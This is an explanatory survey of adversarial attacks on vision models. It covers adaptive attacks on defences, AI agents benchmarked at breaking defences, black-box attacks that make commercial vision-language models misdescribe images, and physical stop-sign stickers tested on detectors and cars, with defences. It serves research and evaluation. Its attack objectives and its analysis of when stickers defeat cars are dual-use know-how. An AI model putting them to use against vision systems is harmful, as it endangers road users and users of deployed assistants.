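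An evaluation can also fail because the attack ignores the defence. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. For example, a camera system might use a second network to reject suspicious pictures. The second network catches an ordinary attack that fools the classifier, so an adaptive attack searches for a picture that fools both. If the developer changes the defence, the tester needs a new attack.

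*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows that a supposedly adaptive attack can still be weak. In one defence paper, the adaptive attack did about as well as one that ignored the defence. The defence's developers had run PGD several times on each image and averaged the finished adversarial examples. Averaging failed attempts seldom produces a successful one, so Tramèr and colleagues suggest averaging the gradients at every step instead.

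These errors are common in published work. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017. Athalye and colleagues broke seven or eight defences in 2018 (counts differ), and Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 in 2020. Another team broke nine in 2022. According to Carlini and colleagues, later analysis has shown more than 30 peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, and researchers no longer consider breaking a single one worth publishing. The attackers didn't choose their targets at random, so these counts don't give the failure rate of defences in general. But they are a good reason to distrust a new defence that only its inventors have attacked.

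Some warning signs are visible in the results themselves:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step does more damage than many small ones | An iterated attack should find at least as strong a change |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attack | The white-box attacker could have used the same method, so the gradients are probably misleading |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the picture with one from another class |
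| A larger budget doesn't lower accuracy | It still allows every change that the smaller one did |
| Random noise finds errors that the attack missed | The search is working less well than guesswork |
| Accuracy is still falling at the last step | The attack stopped too early |
| The adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence | The adaptation probably doesn't suit the defence |

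An evaluation without any of these signs can still be wrong, since an attack can pass every check and simply not be good enough.

### AI agents that attack defences

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so many defences never face one. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether AI agents could carry out these attacks. They searched 612,495 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations from 46 papers to run. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and it breaks a defence if the model's accuracy under attack falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

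Their agent worked in four stages, and the benchmark's first version shows how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code, got with the 51 real defences:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on a picture | 31 |
| Get gradients from it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterated attack work | 11 |

Many of the failures had little to do with robustness. The agent couldn't get the code for 20 defences into a usable form, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library. The agent broke half of the 22 defences with usable gradients. A developer therefore shouldn't take an agent's failure as evidence that a defence works.

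In the final version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course defences but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones. The models could have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although the team found that giving a model the attack paper didn't help it much. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

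Later results support this, though they measure different tasks. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a written procedure for auditing models that predict patient outcomes from tables of data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs, for a total of $12 and $8 respectively, while GPT-4o completed 11. The procedure specified every attack, so the agents had to implement tests but not invent them. Its only gradient-based attack was a single FGSM step, so a model's good score on the audit would be weak evidence of robustness.

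*Claudini* (2026) is closer to real attack research. Its agents started from a library of existing attacks on language models and designed new ones that beat more than 30 published methods. This work does not show the same for image defences, but the loop of proposing an attack, measuring it and trying again would be similar.

### Making large models misdescribe pictures

Commercial vision-language models keep their weights secret, so attackers use surrogates. A vision encoder $g$ turns a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. The attacker takes a source picture $x$, chooses a target picture with different content, and looks for a small change that makes the two lists point in the same direction:

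$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(g(x+\delta),\ g(x_{\text{target}})\big).$$

An attacker can alter a picture so that surrogate models encode it like a different, target picture. If the commercial model's encoder resembles theirs, the model describes the target instead of the picture that a person sees. M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), compares random crops of the two pictures rather than the whole pictures. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

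Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, noticed that successive crops gave almost unrelated gradients even when they overlapped heavily. The surrogates cut a picture into fixed patches, and a small shift changes what falls into each patch. Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step, among other improvements. The table shows how often each attack succeeded with a budget of 16/255:

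| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (2023), best of three versions | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| AnyAttack (2025) | 28% | 19% | 31% |
| M-Attack (2025) | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2 (2026) | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates | 73% | 75% | 99% |

A tester who used only the 2023 attack would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra resists 98% of attacks. The same model resists 27% when tested with the strongest attack in the table.

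The success rates come from 100 pairs of pictures, so 60% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. GPT-6.1 Sol, itself one of the models under attack, judged whether a description matched the target. By a stricter measure, which requires the description to match every keyword that people had assigned to the target, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 20% of the pictures against GPT-6 Astra. The model often described something similar to the target but seldom described the target in full. The budget also matters, because at 4/255 every attack tested was weak against the two GPT models.

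In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover parts of a picture, query a vision-language model about what the picture shows, and concentrate their changes where covering affects the answer most. One version of the attack, which queries only an open model and not the target beforehand, succeeded on 93% of pictures against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Querying the target itself, 121 times per picture, raised the success rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points.

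M-Attack scored 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one team's experiments and 85% on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 in those of Zhao and colleagues. The two teams used different target pictures and judges, so these results don't establish whether the newer model is easier to fool.

Letting a model reason before it answers does little to protect it from these attacks. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time against OpenAI's o3, which sometimes mentioned odd artefacts in the picture but still described the target. The success rate of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 64% to 60% when the model could reason at length. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which more reasoning reduced attack success against an o1 model only from 46% to 39%. Reasoning probably helps so little because the encoder misrepresents the picture before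 the reasoning starts. McDonald and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much more when training had already made the model fairly robust to attack.

### The dispute over small budgets

Critics object that no real attacker works under a limit of 8/255. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop, tilt or recolour it, or add a border, and the result doesn't have to look untouched. An attacker at the roadside can't adjust individual pixels in a car's camera. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change values at a black-and-white edge by 255 steps, but hardly anyone would notice.

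In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) set no limit on how much an image could change, as long as its meaning survived. They tested 36 image models on six kinds of change, including semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture. The densest pattern in their test with people can move a colour value by about 128 steps, 16 times the usual limit. Six people who sorted such pictures into ten easy classes still got more than 93% right at every density, but most of the models tested alongside them often became much less accurate even at the lowest density.

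These results support the objection that small budgets leave out a lot, but they don't provide a replacement, because nobody searched for the worst pattern for each picture. Although Zimmerli and colleagues call the changes attacks, the test applies fixed alterations and averages the results, much like a corruption test. A determined attacker could probably do more damage.

A good argument for small budgets is that a worst-case search needs a precise limit. "Any change that keeps the meaning" is too imprecise because a person would have to judge every candidate picture. A small norm limit is easy to check and nearly always leaves the right answer unchanged, though there are exceptions. Zimmerli and colleagues cite evidence that robust accuracy on small photographs levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures fool people too. In an experiment by McDonald and colleagues,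 an attack meant to make a highly robust model classify a football as a cube produced a visibly boxier ball.

Defenders also argue that a model that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to be safe under larger ones. This holds only if the real attacker can make those tiny changes. Someone who uploads a file can, and results on commercial models show that such attacks work without access to the weights. Small budgets therefore describe a real threat to filters and assistants that accept uploaded pictures, though not the only one.

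Passing a small-budget test, however, doesn't show that a model resists other attacks. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine types of attack and 20 attack strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. The result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks were, but it shows that resistance to one type of change can't be assumed to extend to others.

Testers should therefore take the budget from the threat model instead of copying 8/255 from earlier papers. For the upload filter, they could combine small pixel changes with crops, rotations and recolouring. For the sign camera, a more realistic budget would limit how much of the sign's face tape may cover, but not how much the colour changes in the covered area.

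## What altered stop signs do to classifiers, detectors and cars

Tape stuck on a stop sign has to work at many distances and angles and in whatever light there is, because the attacker can't control where an approaching car's camera will be. Researchers have tested altered signs on classifiers given cropped photographs, on detectors that have to find the sign themselves, on simulated cars and on commercial cars. Stickers that seemed to work almost perfectly on cropped photographs mostly failed on commercial cars.

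### Stickers designed for many viewpoints

A pattern computed from one photograph can easily stop working when the camera moves. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore searched for a single pattern that works on average over many pictures $x$ of the sign:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|M\delta\| + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(f(x + T_x(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\big].$$

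Here $\delta$ is the pattern, and the mask $M$ confines it to where the stickers will go. $T_x$ shifts and tilts it to match the sign's position in each picture. The loss $L$ is low when the classifier $f$ gives the attacker's chosen wrong label $y^*$, such as "speed limit 45". The pictures include real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, along with artificially altered copies. A pattern that works from only one distance has a high loss on most of the pictures, so the search moves away from it. The first term keeps the change small, and the full method also penalizes colours that a printer can't reproduce.

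The team first photographed each sign in the lab from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. They then ran a drive-by test, filming from a car that started about 250 feet (76 metres) away and drove at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the intended wrong label and read the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

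| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Lab | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers like abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers like graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers like abstract art | German signs, with US stop signs added | 80% | 87.5% |

The famous 100% success rate in the second row comes from only 15 photographs, so it is compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. Some of the successes were also narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

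The target was also easy to attack, because it was a small research network with three convolutional layers and Eykholt and colleagues had its weights. It distinguished 17 types of sign with 91% accuracy on unaltered images. They also cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped less carefully, the share of pictures given the intended wrong label fell to 70%, although the network still misclassified 90%.

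### Do the stickers fool a detector?

A car's camera records whole scenes, not cropped signs. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that changes in distance and angle would protect a moving car from altered signs. They fixed printed, altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it while YOLO, a widely used object detector, analysed the video. The detector rarely got the signs wrong. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball, but only in two frames.

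This is weak evidence that cars are safe, because the team computed each pattern from a single picture, without the variation in viewpoint that Eykholt's method includes. Also, in a controlled test with small printed signs, the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs from 1.5 metres away, so an attack had few detections to prevent. It found 27% of the signs with the strongest close-range pattern.

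Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) followed with a stronger objection in October. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos from Eykholt's group. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues thought the attack had worked on classifiers because the signs were cropped. When each sign is neatly cropped and resized, one 40 feet away looks much like one at 10 feet, apart from the lost detail. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the pattern lands in a slightly different place each time, and the detector can also use the sign's surroundings.

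They went too far in saying that an attack on a sign classifier is of no interest in itself, since a car's sign-reading system may include a classifier. Their experiment was also a transfer test, because Eykholt's group had designed the stickers for a different, much smaller network. But they claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

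Within two months, however, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), by Eykholt's group, described stickers that fooled YOLO. Three of the four objectors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, also fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), including with physical objects, although they needed large changes to the sign. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt's group reported that YOLO v2 missed a sign with two rectangular stickers in 85.0% of 247 indoor frames and 63.5% of 230 outdoor frames.

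### From missed frames to missed stops

A car may still stop when its detector misses the sign in most frames. Driving software usually has a tracker, which accepts an object after the detector finds it in several consecutive frames and drops it only after several consecutive misses. The car also has to start braking early enough, so one detection at 30 metres can be more useful than fifty at 5 metres.

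Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published sticker attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them from the road at distances between 4 and 45 metres, and measured how often each of four detectors missed the sign in each distance range. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and speed control, and had the simulator delete detections at those rates.

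The simulated car never ran an altered sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the attacks had made the detectors miss the sign in 5% to 71% of frames. One attack on YOLO v3, for example, cut the detection rate from 80% to 38% between 20 and 25 metres from the sign, but the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. At 30 mph the car needed only about 15 metres to stop, so it could still detect the sign in time.

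The team then redesigned the stickers to account for the car's motion. They optimized the pattern only for distances at which the car could still stop if it detected the sign. They also gave more weight to small images of the sign, because the camera records more of them as the car approaches. The sign's image doubles in size between 40 and 20 metres and again between 20 and 10, but at a steady speed the first doubling takes twice as long. The table shows how often the simulated car ran the sign, in ten runs per setting. It leaves out speeds at which the car also ran unaltered signs.

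| Attack and detector | Speed | Original stickers | Redesigned stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10%, after a further change |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

RP2 is the method from Eykholt's group, and FTE is an attack from 2022. Speed helps the attacker because a faster car must detect the sign from further away, where the sign appears small and is easier to hide.

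So the second objection was right about the attacks published by then, but wrong about attacks in general. Even the results of zero depend on the car's settings, since they assume it can brake at about 6 m/s². With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the original FTE stickers made the car run the stop sign at 35 mph in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

The simulation may also underestimate how often a car would lose track of a sign, because it deletes each detection independently. Suppose a tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row. If the detector misses 60% of frames at random, any given six frames are all misses only 5% of the time. Real misses tend to come in runs, which makes six in a row more likely.

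### Four cars on a rooftop car park

The same research group later tested cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, which they call C1 to C4 to keep the makers anonymous. C1 displays stop signs on its screen, C3 and C4 display speed limits, and C2 displays both. The team drove on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each run started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect it, and the team drove at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit.

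They tested RP2, FTE and SIB (from 2019), the three published attacks that had hidden physical signs from models other than the one used to design them. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the inventors. They computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tried the results on every car for each type of sign it supported. This gave six attacks on five pairs of car and sign, or 30 combinations, and they ran each combination three times. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

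| Attack | Transfer success in its original paper | Successful combinations out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 out of 30 |

Both successful combinations were attacks on C2's stop sign display, and both worked in all three runs. The other 28 failed every time, including every attack on C2's speed limit display. The attack with the best published record never worked, although its inventors had reported that it fooled one unnamed commercial car.

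Three runs leave a wide margin of error for any one combination, as in the three-run demonstrations discussed earlier. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, because each run contains many chances to detect the sign. That is plausible, but three identical results don't establish it. They stopped at three because testing one car took over two hours, and with 30 runs per sign the daylight would have changed too much.

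They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This figure is closer to a maximum than a minimum, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

The test also measures only what the car displays. When C2 failed to show the stop sign, its driver could still see the sign itself. The same failure would matter much more in a car that stops by itself, but the experiment didn't include one.

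### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that some cars store a sign's location after the sign is out of view. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds before driving on. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there until they had passed its position. The researchers call this spatial memorization. An ordinary tracker, by contrast, keeps a lost object for three seconds at most.

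How often a hiding attack must succeed depends on whether the car remembers the signs it detects. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, and stickers that fool the model in 84.8% of frames would easily win that vote. But if the car remembers every sign it detects, the other 15.2% of frames could be enough to defeat the attack.

To turn this into a formula, let $d$ be the distance over which the car could normally detect the sign, $v$ its speed, and $t$ the time for which it has to see the sign to memorize it. The car covers $vt$ metres in that time, so the approach consists of

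$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

stretches, each long enough for the car to memorize the sign. The attack has to hide the sign in every one. If the stretches are independent, the chance of this is the product of the chances for each stretch.

Researchers usually report the share of frames fooled, $f_i$, for $n$ equal distance ranges and not for these stretches. Each range contains $m/n$ stretches, so it contributes its success rate $m/n$ times to the product. The result is the system-level success rate for hiding attacks, which the paper calls SysHA:

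$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

This example uses the RP2 stickers against YOLO v2, the detector they were designed for, over the last 30 metres. A car at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, covers that distance in about 2.7 seconds, so $m$ is about 2.7 when $t$ is one second. With six ranges, the exponent is about 0.45.

| Distance to the sign | Frames fooled | Chance that the sign stays hidden in this range |
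|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 83% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 53% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 36% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 68% |
| Whole approach | 56.8% on average | 10.5% |

A sticker attack can fool more than half of all frames and still hide a sign throughout the approach only about one time in ten. Assuming that a car needs one second to memorize a sign is generous to the attacker, because one second was the shortest display the team tried and the cars may need less. At half a second, the chance of hiding the sign throughout falls to 1.1%. The paper reports an average of 6.6% over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and memorizing times from 0.05 to 1 second. FTE fools 47.5% of frames, but its corresponding average is 5.2%.

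Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks may not be effective against a whole system, even when the attacker knows the model. That conclusion fits RP2 and FTE better than SIB, which succeeded in 87.1% of frames and still had a system-level success rate of 45.1%. Missing a stop sign on nearly half of all approaches would be a serious fault.

Two assumptions in the formula bias its result in opposite directions. It treats the stretches as independent, but stickers that work well in a given day's light probably work well along the whole approach, which would make complete success more likely than the formula predicts. It also treats a 50% success rate in a stretch as a 50% chance of hiding the sign there, which makes complete success look too likely. At 20 frames per second, a detector that misses the sign in half the frames of a one-second stretch still finds it in about ten, and a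 real car might well keep the sign in memory.

The formula shows that 5 mph was a hard test for the attacker. A car at that speed takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so it has five times as many chances to memorize the sign. For the stickers in the table, SysHA is 20% at 35 mph but about 0.001% at 5 mph. The low success rate on the rooftop could therefore understate how well the same signs would work at normal speeds.

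The attacks fooled only C2, which remembers signs. C1 showed no such memory but still displayed the stop sign in every run, so memory doesn't explain which car failed. The stickers must have worked in nearly every frame to hide a sign from a car with C2's memory at 5 mph. Even a 50% chance of staying hidden over 30 metres would require a success rate of about 95% in each second. Most likely, C2's detector is unusually bad at recognizing altered stop signs, perhaps because its maker tuned it to avoid false alarms, which is one of the possibilities the team suggests.

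### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. Such an attack needs to succeed in only one stretch, because the car will then remember the fake sign until it has passed. The chance of failing in all of them is the product of the separate chances of failure, so the success rate is

$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

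With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, a hiding attack, which must work in all five, succeeds 3% of the time, and a fake sign, which must work in at least one, succeeds 97% of the time. When the success rates per stretch are equal, the fake sign can never do worse, because an attack that works in every stretch also works in at least one.

SIB comes in both forms, so the two can be compared using real measurements. Against the detector it was designed for, the fake sign worked in about a third as many frames as the hiding attack, yet its system-level rate was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding. On six other detectors, the rates were 64.2% for the fake sign and 12.4% for hiding.

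Frame-level results can therefore rank two attacks in the wrong order or make an improvement look more useful than it is. A refinement that makes fake signs work from more distances raised the share of frames fooled by 22 percentage points, but the system-level rate was already 98.2% without it.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fake signs on commercial cars. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to draw pictures that look like street art or logos but that detectors label as traffic signs. The team drove two cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario, with the picture either straight ahead or at the roadside. Between runs, they moved each car away and made sure its memory was clear. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign.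 The overall success rate was 97%.

That is far above the 2 in 30 for hidden signs, as the formulas predict, but the attack was newer and the signs were different, so we can't attribute the whole difference to memory. The fake stop sign worked less well in dimmer light, fooling detectors in 85.4% of frames in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The fake speed limit sign fooled them in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions.

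A car that displays a fake sign won't necessarily brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where the DiffSign picture made the car stop in all ten runs. Three older fake-sign attacks, including SIB, never made it stop. The detector recognized SIB's sign only from about 15 metres away, too late to affect the car's decision. SysAA doesn't account for whether the sign is recognized early enough, so it predicts the car's display better than its behaviour.

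Most people would apparently find a DiffSign picture odd, though a passing driver might not think about it for long. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the picture contained a real sign, and 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life.

### Newer stickers and defences made for signs

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) returns to attacks on classifiers. It puts the altered pattern along the sign's edge, where it covers neither the text nor the symbol and drivers are less likely to notice it. Ji, Hu and colleagues report success rates of up to 90%, and they photographed printed versions from different distances and angles. But they attacked networks that label pictures of signs, so the objection from 2017 still applies. The results don't show whether a detector would miss the sign or a car would fail to respond to it.

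One defense, *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses an auxiliary network to turn random numbers into small changes to the detector's weights. This produces up to ten slightly different detectors for each frame, and each one shuffles blocks of the picture in its own way. A patch designed for one detector is less likely to fool them all, and even an attacker who knows the whole design can't know the random numbers in advance.

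Running ten detectors on every frame cut the speed from 67 frames per second to 5.4 on a small computer meant for vehicles and robots. At that rate, a car going 35 mph travels almost 3 metres between frames. AdROD therefore has a second mode, which uses only the ordinary detector until a tracked object suddenly vanishes for three frames. It then starts the others one at a time and stops as soon as one of them finds the missing object. In this mode, AdROD averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack and ran at almost full speed otherwise.

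| Test with a patched stop sign | Undefended | Ten detectors always on | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own outdoor test, 8–4 m from the sign | 100% missed | – | – |
| Team's own outdoor test, average over distances | – | 2.5% missed | 5.8% missed |
| Outside challenge at 20 km/h, high-resolution patch | 75.9% missed | 31.0% missed | 34.5% missed |
| Outside challenge at 20 km/h, low-resolution patch | 71.9% missed | 21.9% missed | 34.4% missed |

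The outside challenge is the more informative test because other people recorded the video with a different, wide-angle camera. The defence still more than halved the misses, but it was clearly weaker than in the team's own test. The percentages could come from samples as small as 29 and 32 frames, so the differences between the two modes mean little.

Wu and colleagues also tested the whole chain in OpenCDA, a driving simulator, and found that the on-demand mode was fast enough for the car to stop safely at a patched stop sign. This is the right kind of test because a defence could do well on individual frames but still recover the sign too late for the car to stop.

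The on-demand mode, though, can't detect that a sign has vanished unless the ordinary detector has found it at least once. That wasn't a problem in the outdoor test, because the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. But the redesigned FTE stickers from the 2023 simulations fooled YOLO v5 in at least 93% of frames at every distance beyond 20 metres. Stickers like these could keep the car from tracking the sign until it was too late to brake, so the defence would stay off.

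MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, change how a sign classifier is trained instead. Their method, LAMDA, uses a vision-language model to describe each type of sign in words, such as "octagonal red sign; mandatory stop". During training, the classifier learns to match its internal representation of a picture to the description of the right sign. The idea is that features tied to shape, colour and symbol should be harder to disturb than features learned from labels alone. The descriptions are not needed after training, so the classifier runs at its normal speed.

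LAMDA made all four networks tested more accurate on a set of German signs altered with artificial shadows, patches of light or RP2 stickers. The largest gain was on shadowed signs, where one network's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.9%. On signs with stickers, the gains were only 1.9 to 5.1 percentage points, and the same network still misread about 45% of them.

Even these modest gains may disappear against an attacker who designs stickers for the LAMDA network itself. MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed the altered pictures on a separate, fixed classifier and then showed them to every network, so the results measure resistance to transferred attacks. The scores on unaltered pictures also look odd, because the four networks started between 96.0% and 99.5% and the reported gains put all four at 99.99%.

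### Attacks on public roads

Researchers made the altered signs described here and tested them in laboratories, on controlled drives or in simulators, so the results can't show whether anyone has attacked cars on public roads this way.

A real attack could be hard to recognize. Eykholt and colleagues designed some of their stickers to look like ordinary graffiti, and when a car fails to detect a sign, nothing triggers a record of the failure. To tell an attack from an ordinary error after a crash, an investigator would need the video, the sign in its original state and access to the car's detector.

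An attacker also has simpler options, such as covering the sign with a bag or turning it to face the other way. These work on human drivers too and require no knowledge of neural networks. Adversarial stickers are worth the effort mainly to someone who wants automated cars to fail while people notice nothing unusual. Carmakers could look for such attacks by comparing the stop signs on their maps with the ones their cars detect, then inspecting any sign that many cars miss in good light.

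## Making models more robust and measuring the cost

A model that fails a stress test doesn't always need retraining. If a sign-reading camera misreads signs at night, its maker should first show the same pictures to people. If they can't read the signs either, the pictures don't contain the information, and the maker needs a better sensor, more light or a narrower range of operating conditions. Retraining makes sense only if people can read the signs and the model can't.

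A higher test score after a repair doesn't prove that the model is more robust, because it may have learned only to pass that test. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) contains an extreme example using CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. Networks trained on adversarial examples from the one-step FGSM attack kept 84.89% clean accuracy but had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. At 4/255, the same training method gave 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network can learn to resist FGSM's single large step while remaining vulnerable to other adversarial examples nearby, so a developer who tested only with FGSM would probably have concluded that the training worked. Starting each training attack from a random point raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 35.77% at 8/255, but accuracy fell to 0% at 10/255.

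### Training on more varied pictures

The usual way to make a network more robust to corruptions and changed conditions is augmentation, which means randomly altering the training pictures so that the network sees more variety without anyone labelling new ones. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of augmentation on ImageNet. AugMix blends randomly altered copies of each picture, AutoAugment uses combinations of alterations that an automatic search found useful, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. The table gives the mean corruption error (lower is better) on ImageNet-C and a second set of corruptions, ImageNet-C̄.

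| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 76.1% | 71.7% | 74.0% |
| AutoAugment | 76.4% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| CutMix | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.4% |

CutMix has the best clean accuracy, but its error on ImageNet-C is about the same as the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for ResNet-50 in 2019. AugMix beats CutMix by 5.2 points on ImageNet-C but by only 2.4 on the other set, so much of its advantage depends on which corruptions the tester picks.

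Yang and colleagues found that a network's first layers respond most consistently to damaged pictures early in training and later lose some of this stability. One version of the fix they propose resets those layers to an early state partway through training and then changes them only slowly. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 43.1%. Combined with AugMix, it lowered the error on ImageNet-C by another 2.8 points, but clean accuracy fell by 2.0 points and the error on ImageNet-C̄ rose by 1.1.

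Yang and colleagues improved networks that label every pixel of a street scene, but the gains were much smaller in real weather than in simulation. They scored the networks by how well the labelled areas overlap the true ones. On street scenes with simulated corruptions, their method raised one network's score from 36.2 to 39.9. On ACDC's real photographs, that network's average rose only from 42.4 to 42.5, and its score in rain fell from 48.0 to 47.2. A second network gained 3.1 points in simulation and 0.7 in real conditions, and it also got worse in rain. A developer who has improved the sign camera's model on simulated rain therefore still knows very little about how it will perform in real rain.

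Augmentation can also fail to carry over between similar kinds of damage, as in the older experiments where training on one type of blur didn't help with others. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for three more epochs with semi-transparent geometric patterns on half of the pictures. The networks handled new arrangements of the shapes but not new colours, even though some had trained on two colour schemes. Varying the training damage helps with the kinds of variation the developer thought to include. This is a good reason to add photographs from the conditions that caused the failure, because they also vary in ways the developer doesn't have to anticipate.

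Using a larger model is another option. Across their 36 models, Zimmerli and colleagues found that ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2-point lower failure rate on altered pictures, and ten times as many parameters with a 13.4-point lower rate. These figures come from separate fits to models that differ in many other ways, and the larger models tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so they don't reliably show the effect of enlarging a particular model. Data quality also seems to matter. The best model, a version of DINOv2 trained on a curated collection, failed on 10.3% of the altered pictures, and models trained on about 155 times as much data nearly matched it.

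### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random changes of augmentation with the output of an attack. Its objective, which Talluri traces to Madry and colleagues, is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

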